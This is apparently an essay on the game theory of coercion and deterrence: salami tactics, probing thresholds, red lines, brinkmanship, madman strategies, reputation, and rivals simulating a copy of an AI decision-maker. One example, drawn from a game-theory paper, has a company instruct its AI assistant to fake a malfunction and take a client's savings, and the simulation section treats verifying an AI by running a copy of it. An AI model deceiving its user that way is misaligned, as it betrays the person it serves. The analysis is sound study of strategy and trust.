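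Suppose the attacker gains *s* from a slice of size *s* if there is no fight, and loses 20 if there is one. If the attacker thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40, the chance of a fight is *s*/40. Its average gain is *s*(1 − *s*/40) − 20(*s*/40), which is highest when *s* is 10. The average threshold is the same in every row below.

| What the attacker knows about the threshold | Best slice | Chance of a fight | Average gain |
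|---|---|---|---|
| It is 20 | just under 20 | 0 | about 20 |
| It is between 15 and 25 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| It is between 0 and 40 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |

An attacker that is unsure of the defender's threshold takes half as much and loses most of its profit. If it would lose 40 in a fight instead of 20, it takes nothing. The drawback for the defender is that when an attacker does try, a fight follows a quarter of the time.

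Some attackers are less cautious. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) traces many seizures since 1945 to the career ambitions of military officers who wanted to be seen taking land. An officer who wants a promotion may care little about how a fight would harm the state, in which case doubt about the threshold deters them less.

### Probing

Doubt about a fixed rule doesn't last, because the attacker learns something from every slice the defender tolerates. The attacker that loses 40 in a fight wouldn't risk even one slice in a single encounter, but if it can come back a hundred times, it should begin with a slice worth 1. The chance of a fight is 2.5 per cent. If the defender doesn't fight, the attacker has learned that the threshold is above 1 and can take 99 more slices of the same size without risk. Its average gain is 0.975 × 100 − 0.025 × 40 = 96.5.

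A defender could prevent this by drawing a new threshold every time. The attacker could not then infer from one tolerated slice that the next would be tolerated, and each slice worth 1 would bring an expected payoff of 0.975 − 1 = −0.025. The defender would have to be willing to fight over a very small slice one time in forty. Schelling made a similar suggestion, that "an occasional booby trap placed at random" might partly substitute for a reliable tripwire.

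Probes are even less risky if the attacker can disown them. Schelling described how a state tests a commitment by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If it meets resistance, it says the incident was accidental or unauthorised; otherwise it carries on and claims a precedent. War on the Rocks gives the alliance with South Korea as a classic target of repeated probes, each meant to stay below the point at which the allies would retaliate.

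A machine's rule could be especially easy to find in this way. A coastal battery might lock its radar onto any vessel closer than some secret distance, which a rival knows only to be less than 40 kilometres. The rival sends a fishing boat with a supposedly broken engine to 20 kilometres. If the radar locks on, the secret distance is more than 20 kilometres, so the next boat goes to 30. If it doesn't, the next boat goes to 10. Each trip halves the uncertainty, so the rival knows the distance to within 1.25 kilometres after five trips and to within about 40 metres after ten. A human garrison would give less consistent results, because some watch officers are more nervous or more alert than others. The same version of the software may respond in the same way every night, and a rival with a copy of it could test the copy instead of sending boats.

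### Answering every slice

A machine also has some advantages over the parents by the water. It can measure how deep the child is every second, it remembers where he stood an hour ago, and it doesn't get tired of arguing. In Georgia, Russian troops periodically moved border fences forward at night, and a network of sensors could record every metre. But keeping count only limits the loss. If the rule is to fight once total losses reach 20, a rival who knows the rule takes 19 and stops.

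Proportional responses do more to counter salami tactics. In the ten-slice example, the defender could resist only at a cost of 35. Suppose a machine could block or reverse a single seizure at a cost of 8, perhaps by putting drones on the disputed ground before the other side's troops dig in. By Maass's comparison, defending a slice worth 10 this way is worthwhile if the response succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. Even a defender that weighs each slice alone would then resist every time, without having to convince anyone that it would start a large war over a small piece of land. Maass similarly advises governments to fortify the likely targets, react before the attacker consolidates control, and have less costly ways to retaliate.

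Punishment works less well if it lets the attacker keep the slice. Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, estimated that Western sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, and Russia kept Crimea. An attacker that is sure it will be punished but expects to keep the slice goes ahead if its present and future gains exceed its losses from the seizure and the punishment. If a slice is worth 10 to the attacker, which loses 2 in taking it and can then gain another 20, the punishment has to exceed 28 to deter it. A punishment of about 10, in proportion to the slice, is much too small unless the attacker also expects the machine to punish later slices reliably enough that they are no longer worth taking.

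Two machines may also disagree about what is proportionate. If each rates the other's attacks as 10 per cent more severe than the attacker does, and retaliates to match its own rating, the attacks double in severity after about seven exchanges.

### Who did it, and did it happen?

A machine has to know who is responsible for a small encroachment before it can respond. In March 1812, 70 Georgians and nine Floridians calling themselves "Patriots" seized Amelia Island in Spanish Florida. President Madison had sent the man who gathered them. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed the operation, but he told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the territory back. In Crimea in 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms took over the parliament and the airports. President Vladimir Putin suggested that they were local people who might have bought their uniforms in shops, and only later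 admitted that Russian troops had been involved.

Such denials don't have to be fully convincing. With eight slices left, the agent that reasons backward stands to lose 40 by yielding to a hostile state and 35 by fighting, so it fights only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that a hostile state is behind the seizure. A machine can sift the evidence faster than a ministry, but the attacker controls much of that evidence and needs to create only modest doubt.

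The two sides may also dispute what happened. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, imagines the Soviet Union taking Berlin in steps, each with an excuse. A Red Army division arrives to keep things calm after border clashes. The Soviets cut the corridor to West Berlin and call it an exercise of sovereignty. When the city runs short of supplies, the East Germans offer to provide them. At each step Western leaders ask whether this is an invasion, and by the time they have an answer, the Soviets have taken the city. Jenny Mathers, a specialist on Russia at Aberystwyth University, told the Kyiv Independent that NATO's members still lack a strong consensus on how to respond to ambiguous, low-level Russian actions. An alliance that installed an automatic response would have to settle that disagreement when it wrote the rule.

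A rule strict enough to trigger a fight over every slice will also trigger fights over accidents. Schelling pointed out that no government is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Suppose the defender that fights for the first slice has a 5 per cent chance each year of fighting by mistake. If it loses 35 in each fight, it loses 1.75 a year to mistakes on average. After about eleven and a half years, those losses exceed the 20 that the agent reasoning backward gave up. The strict rule is still far better than losing all 100, as long as 35 is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a fight, which it isn't if the fight could become a nuclear war.

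### Sharp and vague red lines

A red line is a limit that a state announces, with a threat against anyone who crosses it. In Cold War Berlin, the Western powers had a clear one around the western sectors, where they kept about 12,000 troops. Those troops could not have beaten the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed that the matter would not stop there. The area was also too small for anyone to ignore even a slight encroachment. An attacker therefore could not take a piece small enough to avoid a response, whereas the vaguer commitment to the whole city had left room for the Wall. The line was less clear at Steinstücken, a small western enclave outside the city limits, where the two sides maneuvered over whether the commitment applied and whether it covered the way in.

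A sharp line also lets a rival see what it can do without crossing it. In 1948 the Soviets cut the land routes to West Berlin without entering it. The harm from a blockade builds slowly, so no single moment calls for a violent response. Western aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, leaving the Soviets to decide whether to shoot at them. The Soviets chose not to and eventually lifted the blockade. Brodie, in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, took the blockade and the later probes of 1958 and 1961 as evidence that the Soviets were reluctant to push too hard. If he was right, they might have shown some of the caution credited to the sharp line even without it.

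The Eisenhower administration was deliberately vague about Quemoy. It announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on the island, depending on whether it judged the attack to be part of an assault on Formosa, now Taiwan. China never took Quemoy, but the vagueness did not leave Washington free to walk away, because from 1958 the Chinese kept up enough pressure to make any withdrawal look like a retreat. The outcome may have been worse in Korea, where Schelling thought the war might have begun as a low-level incident that the attackers hoped would fall below the American threshold.

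Attackers seem to prefer unclear boundaries. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, meaning an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. That figure alone doesn't show that vagueness invites seizure, because much disputed land is of this kind, but the study also found that grey areas make it easier to take land without provoking a war.

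A government can be vague about its threshold because it hasn't chosen one. But conventional software with a numerical trigger has an exact number in its code, even if the public statement is vague, and a rival who finds that number knows the threshold precisely. A system that interprets a loosely worded instruction case by case could keep the threshold unclear for longer, but its owner might not know where it was either.

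Altman thinks clear words are "no panacea" and that the best protection is often a tripwire of soldiers, as in West Berlin, although deploying one can itself be a provocation. An automated battery on a disputed island might open fire sooner than any garrison. But destroying it would kill none of its owner's soldiers, so it would be easier for a government to let the matter drop if it wanted to.

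## Madness, anger and threats that leave something to chance

A government with no good answer to small seizures may threaten something much larger, such as nuclear war, but carrying out that threat would ruin the government itself. Suppose each side values a disputed island at 5 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A sane leader won't fight a nuclear war over the island, and an opponent that knows this will take it.

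Let *p* be the target's estimate of the probability of disaster if it defies the threat, and *s* its estimate of the probability of disaster even if it complies. Its expected loss is 100*p* if it defies. If it complies, it loses 5 for certain, plus an expected 100*s*. The target therefore yields only if *p* − *s* exceeds 5 percentage points. Because the decision depends on the target's own estimates, a bluff can work and a sincere threat can fail.

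| How the target sees the threatener | *p* | *s* | *p* − *s* | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane and fully in control | 0% | 0% | 0% | defies |
| Sane, but events could get out of hand | 7% | 1% | 6% | yields |
| Furious if defied, calm otherwise | 20% | 2% | 18% | yields |
| Liable to do anything at any time | 30% | 27% | 3% | defies |

The leader in the last row is the most frightening but gives the target almost no assurance.

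### Leaving the outcome to chance

One way to raise *p* is to make a threat that you don't fully control. Schelling (1980) set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If you tell a rival that you may or may not retaliate, and the choice will still be yours, the rival can guess that you will prefer not to. But if someone in a rowing boat rocks it hard enough that it might tip over, his companion has a reason to do what he wants, even though neither of them wants to drown.

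States can raise the risk of all-out war by fighting a limited war, putting forces on alert or flying close to the other side's aircraft. Schelling pointed out that a government can't do this just by telling its enemy that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control.

Brinkmanship means pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, where a climber may slip and drag down the person roped to him. A rival who defies such a threat and survives learns little from it, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. This makes the threat much harder to probe than a fixed threshold.

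Threatening a small risk of disaster can also work better than threatening certain disaster, for the same reason that occasional resistance beat constant resistance in Chicken. Suppose the threatener gains 5 if the target yields and loses 100 in a war, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the target will ignore any threat, perhaps because the message never arrives. Threatening certain war is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 on average. Threatening a 6 per cent risk of war still makes a calculating target yield, and is worth 4.5 − 0.1 × 0.06 × 100 = 3.9.

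However, the risk of war must be higher if the target defies the threat than if it complies. Schelling compared a threat that goes off by mistake to a guard dog that bites people who aren't trespassing. If the dog is half as likely to bite an innocent person as a trespasser, *s* is half of *p*, and the target yields only when *p* exceeds 10 per cent. At that point *s* is 5 per cent, so the threatener faces an expected loss of 5 from war even if the target yields, which cancels its whole gain. If *s* is only a fifth of *p*, the target yields once *p* passes 6.25 per cent, and the threatener keeps about 3.75 of its gain.

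### Whether anyone would run the lottery

Schelling imagined the purest version of a threat that leaves something to chance as a small black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with odds the Russians know, and if the wrong number comes up, the box starts a total war. It keeps running until they comply, and its owner can't stop it.

Suppose the daily risk is 1 per cent. A target that expects to hold out for six days faces a total risk of about 5.9 per cent, so it would do better to concede at once. But a target that expects the owner to back down after three days will wait.

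The owner runs the same risk. If it can switch the box off, each further spin carries an expected loss of 1 (1 per cent of 100). If the owner looks only one day ahead, another spin is worthwhile when it has more than a 20 per cent chance of making the target give in, because the island is worth 5. A calculating government could choose to run the lottery for a while, although it would never choose certain war over the island. The target knows that such a government would also stop once the chance of success looked too small. Schelling noted that the more automatic the mechanism is, the less reason the target has to test the owner's nerve. But if nobody can switch the box off and the target never complies, the chance of war passes 50 per cent after 69 days.

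The political scientist Robert Powell objected that when both sides have nuclear forces that would survive an attack, a rational leader will stop short of all-out war even after an accident or a limited strike. Someone would have to act irrationally for the crisis to end in disaster, so a threat leaves something to chance only if that is plausible.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott accept that accidents alone can't explain the leverage in brinkmanship, because even an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't start a nuclear war until somebody decides to respond. They think the uncertainty comes largely from the person deciding, who may be frightened, humiliated or bent on revenge, or may misread what the enemy is doing. Leaders also may not control everyone below them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over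 Cuba without Moscow's permission. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to escort it back carried nuclear-tipped missiles.

Pauly and McDermott offer a theory with historical illustrations, so they don't show how often fear of a rival's emotions has changed the outcome of a crisis. But if they are right, handing the decision to an unemotional, calculating machine would remove much of the danger that makes brinkmanship work, because after an accident the machine would again compare 5 with 100 and stop.

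A random number generator doesn't solve this by itself. If the result is "war" but the agent still has to give the order, an agent that recalculates will refuse. The result has to trigger the disaster directly or bind the agent to a policy it can't reconsider.

### Nixon's madman theory

Daniel Ellsberg proposed another remedy in his 1959 lecture *The Political Uses of Madness*. He argued that a blackmailer who threatens a very destructive war is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), explains that Ellsberg meant two kinds of madness. One blackmailer is unpredictable, and his victim thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that he will take any given action. The other is perfectly consistent but has unusual goals, such as caring nothing about the destruction a war would cause.

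The two kinds of blackmailer have very different values of *p* − *s*. If a blackmailer is 1 per cent likely to attack whatever the victim does, both probabilities are 1 per cent and the difference is zero. A blackmailer who values one island above the survival of his country will fight if refused but has no reason to fight once he has the island, so the difference is large.

Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war in Vietnam, and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. In October 1969, he ordered a nuclear alert to back this up. Eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away and circled nearby. Nixon also instructed his adviser Henry Kissinger to shake his head sadly and tell the Soviet ambassador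 that the president was out of control.

The alert did not end the war. The Soviets noticed it but couldn't tell what it was for. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) cites some evidence that the Soviets thought Washington wanted them to back off from a border conflict with China. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, later said that his side had understood that Nixon wanted to seem unpredictable. The North Vietnamese could also see him withdrawing American troops step by step, which left him with less force to back his threats.

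The alert was still physically dangerous. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two B-52s flew so close together that a classified military report called the operation unsafe. Nixon had raised the risk of an accident without convincing Hanoi that it could reduce that risk by making peace. Latham (2026), in *Trump’s erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, judges the alert a little more favorably, writing that it appears to have made the Soviets more cautious. That was still far short of peace on Nixon's terms.

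### Leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus classifies perceived madness by whether rivals think the leader calculates rationally from extreme preferences or doesn't weigh consequences at all, and by whether they see the madness as covering every issue or only some. She illustrates the four combinations with Adolf Hitler over the Sudetenland, Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin, Saddam Hussein, and Muammar al-Qaddafi.

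McManus expects leaders to have the most success when their extreme preferences are confined to the issue in dispute. Foreign governments at first saw Hitler this way, as a man obsessed with uniting Germans in one state. A rival could believe both that he would fight for the Sudetenland and that he would be satisfied once he had it. The second belief turned out to be badly wrong, which gives targets a reason to be suspicious of the next leader who seems to have only one obsession. McManus warns that other factors also affected the outcomes in all four of her cases.

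Her larger study, *Crazy like a Fox* (2021), was the first to test the theory statistically across many leaders. She used news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness, then examined how it related to general deterrence (whether others challenge a state in the first place) and to bargaining once a crisis has begun. A reputation for madness weakened general deterrence. It was sometimes harmful in crisis bargaining too, though it may have helped under certain conditions.

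The study attributes the harm to a commitment problem, meaning that rivals don't trust a madman to leave them alone if they give in. According to the abstract of a talk on the same research, also titled *Crazy Like a Fox*, perceived madness makes threats more believable but also makes promises of peace less believable, especially when the reputation is very strong. In the terms used here, both *p* and *s* rise.

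A correlation like this can't settle the matter alone, because leaders who pick fights may both acquire a reputation for madness and attract challenges, even if the reputation has no effect. *Madman or Mad Genius*, a recent paper, argues that research has underestimated the international benefits of the madman strategy, but that leaders face significant barriers at home.

Seitz and Talmadge reached a negative verdict from individual cases, first in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020) and again when they applied their argument to Donald Trump's tariffs. One difficulty they identify is that leaders struggle to persuade anyone that they are truly mad, so *p* stays low. As vice president, Nixon was impressed by Khrushchev's bluster over Berlin but correctly judged it a bluff. Another is that erratic behaviour obscures the demand, so the target doesn't know how to comply. Canada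 heard complaints about its defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and trade practices, and couldn't tell which concession would satisfy Trump.

The remaining difficulty is reassuring the target that complying will end the threat. Canada agreed to renegotiate its trade treaty with the United States during Trump's first term, and he later reopened the issue. Seitz and Talmadge borrow Pauly's example of a police officer who shouts "stop, though I may decide to shoot anyway". They accept that Trump won some concessions, including from Britain, but credit these mostly to American economic strength. That is plausible, though a few prominent cases can't show how much a calmer president with the same economy would have won.

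Latham adds that the pose works only if it is exceptional, and that once people expect unpredictability, "it loses its coercive force". This is true of bluster, because every threat a leader abandons lowers the target's estimate of *p*. It isn't true of chance in general, because a known 7 per cent risk of disaster is just as bad on the tenth day as on the first. The economist Sandeep Baliga, interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security*, also mostly rejects the madman theory and follows Schelling in thinking that consistent behaviour deters better. A threat that leaves the outcome to chance can still be consistent if the odds depend on what the target does.

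### Anger as a commitment

Anger may work better than madness, because people usually direct it at whoever provoked them. The economist Robert Frank gave an example in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Smith covets Jones's leather briefcase, which is worth $200. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. A calculating Jones would let it go, so Smith can safely steal it. If Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court at any cost, Smith leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never loses the $300.

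Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, had made a similar argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Angry people punish and grateful people reward even when doing so no longer benefits them. Anger at defiance raises *p*, and gratitude for compliance lowers *s*. Someone who reliably feels both is therefore better at coercion than a calculating decision-maker who can't commit or a madman.

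Diplomats sometimes appeal to anger in this way. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Kissinger warned that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the region. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that his colleagues in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Iraq's foreign minister that the American people would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical weapons. Because Baker's threat was conditional, it gave Iraq a good reason not to use the weapons without making restraint seem any riskier.

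Anger doesn't always stop when the target gives in. Pauly and McDermott write that the siege of Tyre in 332 BC so enraged Alexander the Great that he let his troops take revenge on the survivors. A target that has resisted for months may decide that surrender won't save it.

Experiments on ordinary negotiation suggest that volatile anger can extract concessions. *The Advantages of Being Unpredictable*, by Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues (2013), reports three. In one, pairs of people bargained face to face, and one member either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. In another, participants received angry or happy messages from a simulated opponent. In the third, participants read about a negotiator who was either consistently angry or switched between anger and disappointment. In all three, people conceded more to the inconsistent negotiator, apparently because they felt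 less in control of the outcome.

These results fit the madman theory better than the historical cases do, but the stakes were much smaller. Someone who gives way to a moody negotiator gets a poor deal and can then leave, while a state that gives way to a moody nuclear power has to keep dealing with it, so *s* matters far more. McManus also cites evidence from the Berlin crisis that anger can influence an opponent when it comes from a usually stoic leader. The leader's usual calm may help because it suggests that the anger is a response to this particular provocation and will pass.

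An emotion makes a threat credible only if it is hard to fake. Frank thought that involuntary signs such as blushing help people recognise one another's dispositions. A machine can easily produce a furious message, and at least one AI model has played the madman in a simulated crisis, but neither behaviour proves that the machine will later act against its own interests.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans evolved a distaste for cheating because natural selection could produce it more easily than an accurate calculation of when cheating would damage one's reputation. It argues that training probably won't give AI systems the same shortcut. Even if an AI did bind itself to a promise, people who couldn't read its mind couldn't tell that promise from a lie. They would have the same difficulty with an AI that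 claimed to be vengeful.

### A small doubt in a long series

A calculating agent can also benefit from other people's uncertainty about whether it is calculating. Reinhard Selten (1978) described the underlying problem in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the competitor opens a shop, the chain can either share the market and earn 2 or start a price war and earn nothing.

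A price war in the last town is pointless because there are no later competitors to deter. The chain will share that market whatever happened earlier, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 competitors therefore open shops, and the chain earns 40 instead of the 100 it would have earned had they stayed out. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the chain's place he would fight early on anyway.

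The ten slices of land in the previous section gave a different result because one fight protected everything the defender still held. Here each competitor is new, so a price war protects the next town only if it changes what the next competitor believes.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small doubt is enough to change those beliefs. Suppose an agent faces a series of rivals, one per crisis, each of whom sees what happened in earlier crises. A rival gains 0.5 if it challenges and the agent yields, and loses 0.5 if the agent fights. Each rival thinks the agent is probably a calculator, which loses 1 by fighting and gains more than 1 whenever a rival stays away, but sees some chance that the agent is a tough type that always fights.

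With one crisis left, a calculating agent yields if challenged, so the rival stays away only if it thinks the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to be tough. With two crises left, 25 per cent is enough. At that probability, a calculating agent that is challenged will fight one time in three in order to look tough in the last crisis. The total chance of a fight is then 50 per cent, half from the tough type and half from the calculating type, which is enough to make the challenge unprofitable. Each additional crisis halves the probability required.

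| Crises left | Chance of true toughness that keeps a rival away |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 50% |
| 2 | above 25% |
| 4 | above 6.3% |
| 7 | above 0.8% |
| 10 | above 0.1% |

If a calculating agent faces 20 crises and its rivals begin with a 1 per cent doubt that it is calculating, the first 14 rivals stay away without a fight. Challenges start only when six crises are left.

A fully transparent calculator can't do this. Its rivals know that the chance of true toughness is zero, so Selten's reasoning applies and they all challenge it. This is probably the clearest sense in which transparency alone makes a calculating agent easier to coerce, since an opaque agent could have the same payoffs and intelligence. The result depends on rivals being able to do the mathematics and see how earlier crises ended. It also doesn't apply to an agent that keeps to a policy of fighting, since a rival who reads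 that policy will see that the toughness is real.

### Building the resource into a machine

Machines don't need human emotions to gain some of these advantages. The kind of madness that McManus thinks most useful is compatible with perfect calculation. A government could build an AI commander that values a particular island at 150 and a war at −100. It would fight for the island without anger, and a rival who read its goals would find that *p* is high and *s* is close to zero. But the government still values the island at 5, so if the rival attacks anyway, the machine starts a war that the government would much rather have avoided.

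A lottery limits that loss. The owner could program the machine to respond to defiance with a 7 per cent risk of disaster and to compliance with none, and publish the odds. No human madman can separate the two cases so cleanly. But the machine would need good sensors. Suppose it misses a fifth of real violations and mistakes a fifth of compliant behaviour for violations. Then the risk after defiance, *p*, is 5.6 per cent and the risk after compliance, *s*, is 1.4 per cent. The difference of 4.2 points is too small to make a calculating target comply. The owner would have to raise the programmed risk above 8.3 per cent to make the threat work again, which would also raise everybody's risk of a disaster triggered by mistake.

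The owner could instead randomise which kind of machine it builds. If one battery in a hundred always fights and the other 99 recalculate, a rival who can't tell them apart has the 1 per cent doubt that Kreps and Wilson's agent needs. If the rival obtains a particular battery's software, it no longer has that doubt about that battery.

A government might not be willing to set up a lottery over nuclear war. It would have to give up the power to cancel the draw, and leaders dislike limiting their options, as Horowitz observed. It would also have to tell its own citizens. Schelling remarked that governments have strong public-relations reasons not to point out that they might blunder into war, even when the risk helps them. They can usually leave the risk unspoken because limited wars and alerts also have other purposes, whereas a published lottery's only purpose is to create that risk. A government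 might find it easier to accept the odds of a lesser disaster, such as a temporary loss of satellites or a costly cyberattack, and a rival might find those odds easier to believe.

An opaque machine may create doubt about what it will do, even if nobody intended it to. Schelling thought even an orderly government made decisions imperfectly, and that its choice in a crisis might depend on who was in the room or which study was finished. Replacing those people with one program could remove some of that uncertainty, but a program that nobody fully understands adds uncertainty of a different kind.

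Doubt about what an opaque machine will do is a poor substitute for a lottery. A rival that can't tell what the machine will do if defied probably can't tell what it will do if obeyed either, so *s* may rise as much as *p*. The machine's owner doesn't know the odds any better than the rival does and can't adjust them.

The doubt also fades if the machine keeps backing down. Suppose a rival starts out treating every frequency of violent response as equally likely. Under the standard rule for learning from such a record, its estimate of that frequency after *n* crises in which the machine yielded is 1/(*n* + 2). After 18 such crises the estimate is 5 per cent, and the rival no longer has a reason to concede, even if *s* is zero.

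## When a rival can simulate the machine

The rival in the last example needed 18 real crises to learn that it could safely defy an opaque machine. With a copy of the software, it could simulate those crises on its own computers in an afternoon.

A rival could, in principle, put an AI decision-maker through the same crisis a thousand times, changing one detail each time. To do this, it might steal the program, obtain the commercial model the program was built on, or send questions to a version that the owner left open to the public. An intelligence service can study a president's speeches and question former aides, but it can't run repeated tests like these on the president.

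### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much a rival who knows an agent's policy can gain over what it could secure against the best policy. Let *B* be the rival's average payoff when it plays its best response to the agent's policy, and let *v* be the lowest *B* that the agent could hold the rival to with any policy. Then:

exploitability = *B* − *v*

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An agent that plays each move a third of the time holds every rival to an average of 0, so *v* is 0. If the agent always plays rock, the rival can win every time by playing paper, so the agent's exploitability is 1. If the agent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25.

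The agent that chooses at random among all three moves, with equal probability, has an exploitability of 0. A rival can read its entire program and gain nothing if it learns only these probabilities. If the rival can also foresee the next move, it wins every round. A copy of the software may reveal only the probabilities or the next move as well, depending on where the randomness comes from.

### Paying to look

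*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this situation. One player, the simulator, can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn exactly what the other player is about to do, and then plays the best response. The other player either can't tell whether it has been simulated or can't react to knowing.

Their main example is about trust. Alice is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble could instead take the whole $150,000 by instructing the assistant to fake a malfunction. Without simulation, Bobble would very probably cheat, so Alice walks away and neither gains anything.

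Bobble then shares part of the source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in isolation and find out whether it will cheat. Bobble would never cheat if she always paid for this, so her money would be wasted, but would always cheat if she never paid. In equilibrium, Alice pays some of the time and Bobble cheats some of the time.

Trusting Bobble blindly saves Alice $7,000 but loses her $100,000 whenever Bobble cheats, so she is indifferent between looking and trusting it blindly when Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by cheating when Alice hasn't looked, so it is indifferent when she trusts it blindly one time in six and looks the other five. At these rates, her average gain is 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000.

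If the programmer charged only $1,000, Alice would still simulate Bobble five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and not cheating. Bobble would cheat 1 per cent of the time instead of 7. But no fee, however low, guarantees a good outcome, because there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without paying the programmer.

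### Who gains from simulation

The ability to simulate can help or harm either player. The table compares four of the games that Kovařík and colleagues analysed, with the simulator's payoff first. Simulating costs $7,000 in Alice's game and nothing in the others.

| Game | Nobody can simulate | Simulator looks |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, +0.8 | +1, −1 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
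| Alice and Bobble (thousands of dollars) | 0, 0 | 16.25, 25 |
| Joint business with a password | 100, 100 | no deal |

In the guessing game, each player picks a number. The simulator wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't, so simulating the other player turns a game it usually loses into one it always wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. In all such games, simulation can only help the simulator and harm the simulated player. A duel between an air-defence battery and the aircraft it is tracking is nearly zero-sum, so the owner has good reason to hide the battery's software.

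In the commitment game, by contrast, the ability to simulate hurts the simulator, even though simulating is free and voluntary. The simulated player chooses left or right, and the simulator chooses up or down. Left gives the simulated player a higher payoff whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, it therefore plays left and the simulator responds with down, so the simulated player gets 1 and the simulator gets 2. If the simulator is going to simulate, however, the simulated player can choose right. The simulator's best response is then up, which gives the simulated player 2 and the simulator 1.

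Alice and Bobble both gain because only mistrust had kept them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, except some with tied payoffs, both players can do better if simulation takes few enough resources.

In the last game, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. One partner then protects her profits with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess the password and take the money, but a wrong guess would send him to jail, so without simulation he doesn't try. If he can foresee the password by simulation, she expects to lose her profits and refuses to start the business. A military alliance could have a similar problem if each member could simulate the other's systems and find their weakest points.

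### Chicken with a copy

In Chicken, suppose the rival has a copy of the machine and can simulate it without lowering the rival's own payoff. The machine's owner fixes in advance whether it will swerve or go straight. If the owner chooses "swerve", the rival sees this and goes straight, and the machine gets −1. If the owner chooses "straight", the rival swerves and the machine gets +1. The owner therefore gains from the machine being simulated, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel in full view of the other driver.

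Kovařík and colleagues find the same for Chicken in general. If the rival is paid to simulate the machine and so always does, the only remaining equilibrium is the one that favours the machine. If simulation costs the rival anything, both equilibria in which one driver always swerves remain. A rival that is sure the machine will swerve goes straight without paying to simulate it, and an owner who expects this has no reason to build a machine that goes straight.

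The equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random is less durable. A rival that knew the machine's next move would average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 instead of −0.1, so this equilibrium holds only if simulating the machine subtracts at least 0.9 from the rival's payoff.

In the model, the rival looks and then does whatever is best for itself, so the model leaves out stubborn rivals that go straight regardless of what they see.

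A calculating agent picks the best response to what its rival has done, rather than taking an action fixed in advance. A rival with a copy of its program can run the copy on a scenario in which the rival has thrown out the steering wheel, and see that it swerves. Before this test, the rival might have thought there was a 15 per cent chance that the machine would go straight regardless. Throwing out the wheel would then have had an expected payoff of 1 − 11 × 0.15 = −0.65, so the rival would have kept it. After the test, the rival throws out the wheel and expects +1.

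The table shows the outcome when a rival learns each of five policies before committing to anything. The agent can always hold the rival's payoff to −1 by going straight, so *v* is −1.

| Policy the copy reveals | Rival's best response | Agent's payoff | Rival's payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | swerve | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go straight one time in five, at random | swerve | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
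| Go straight only if the rival's wheel is gone | keep the wheel and go straight | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Best-respond to what the rival has done | throw out the wheel | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Always swerve | go straight | −1 | +1 | 2 |

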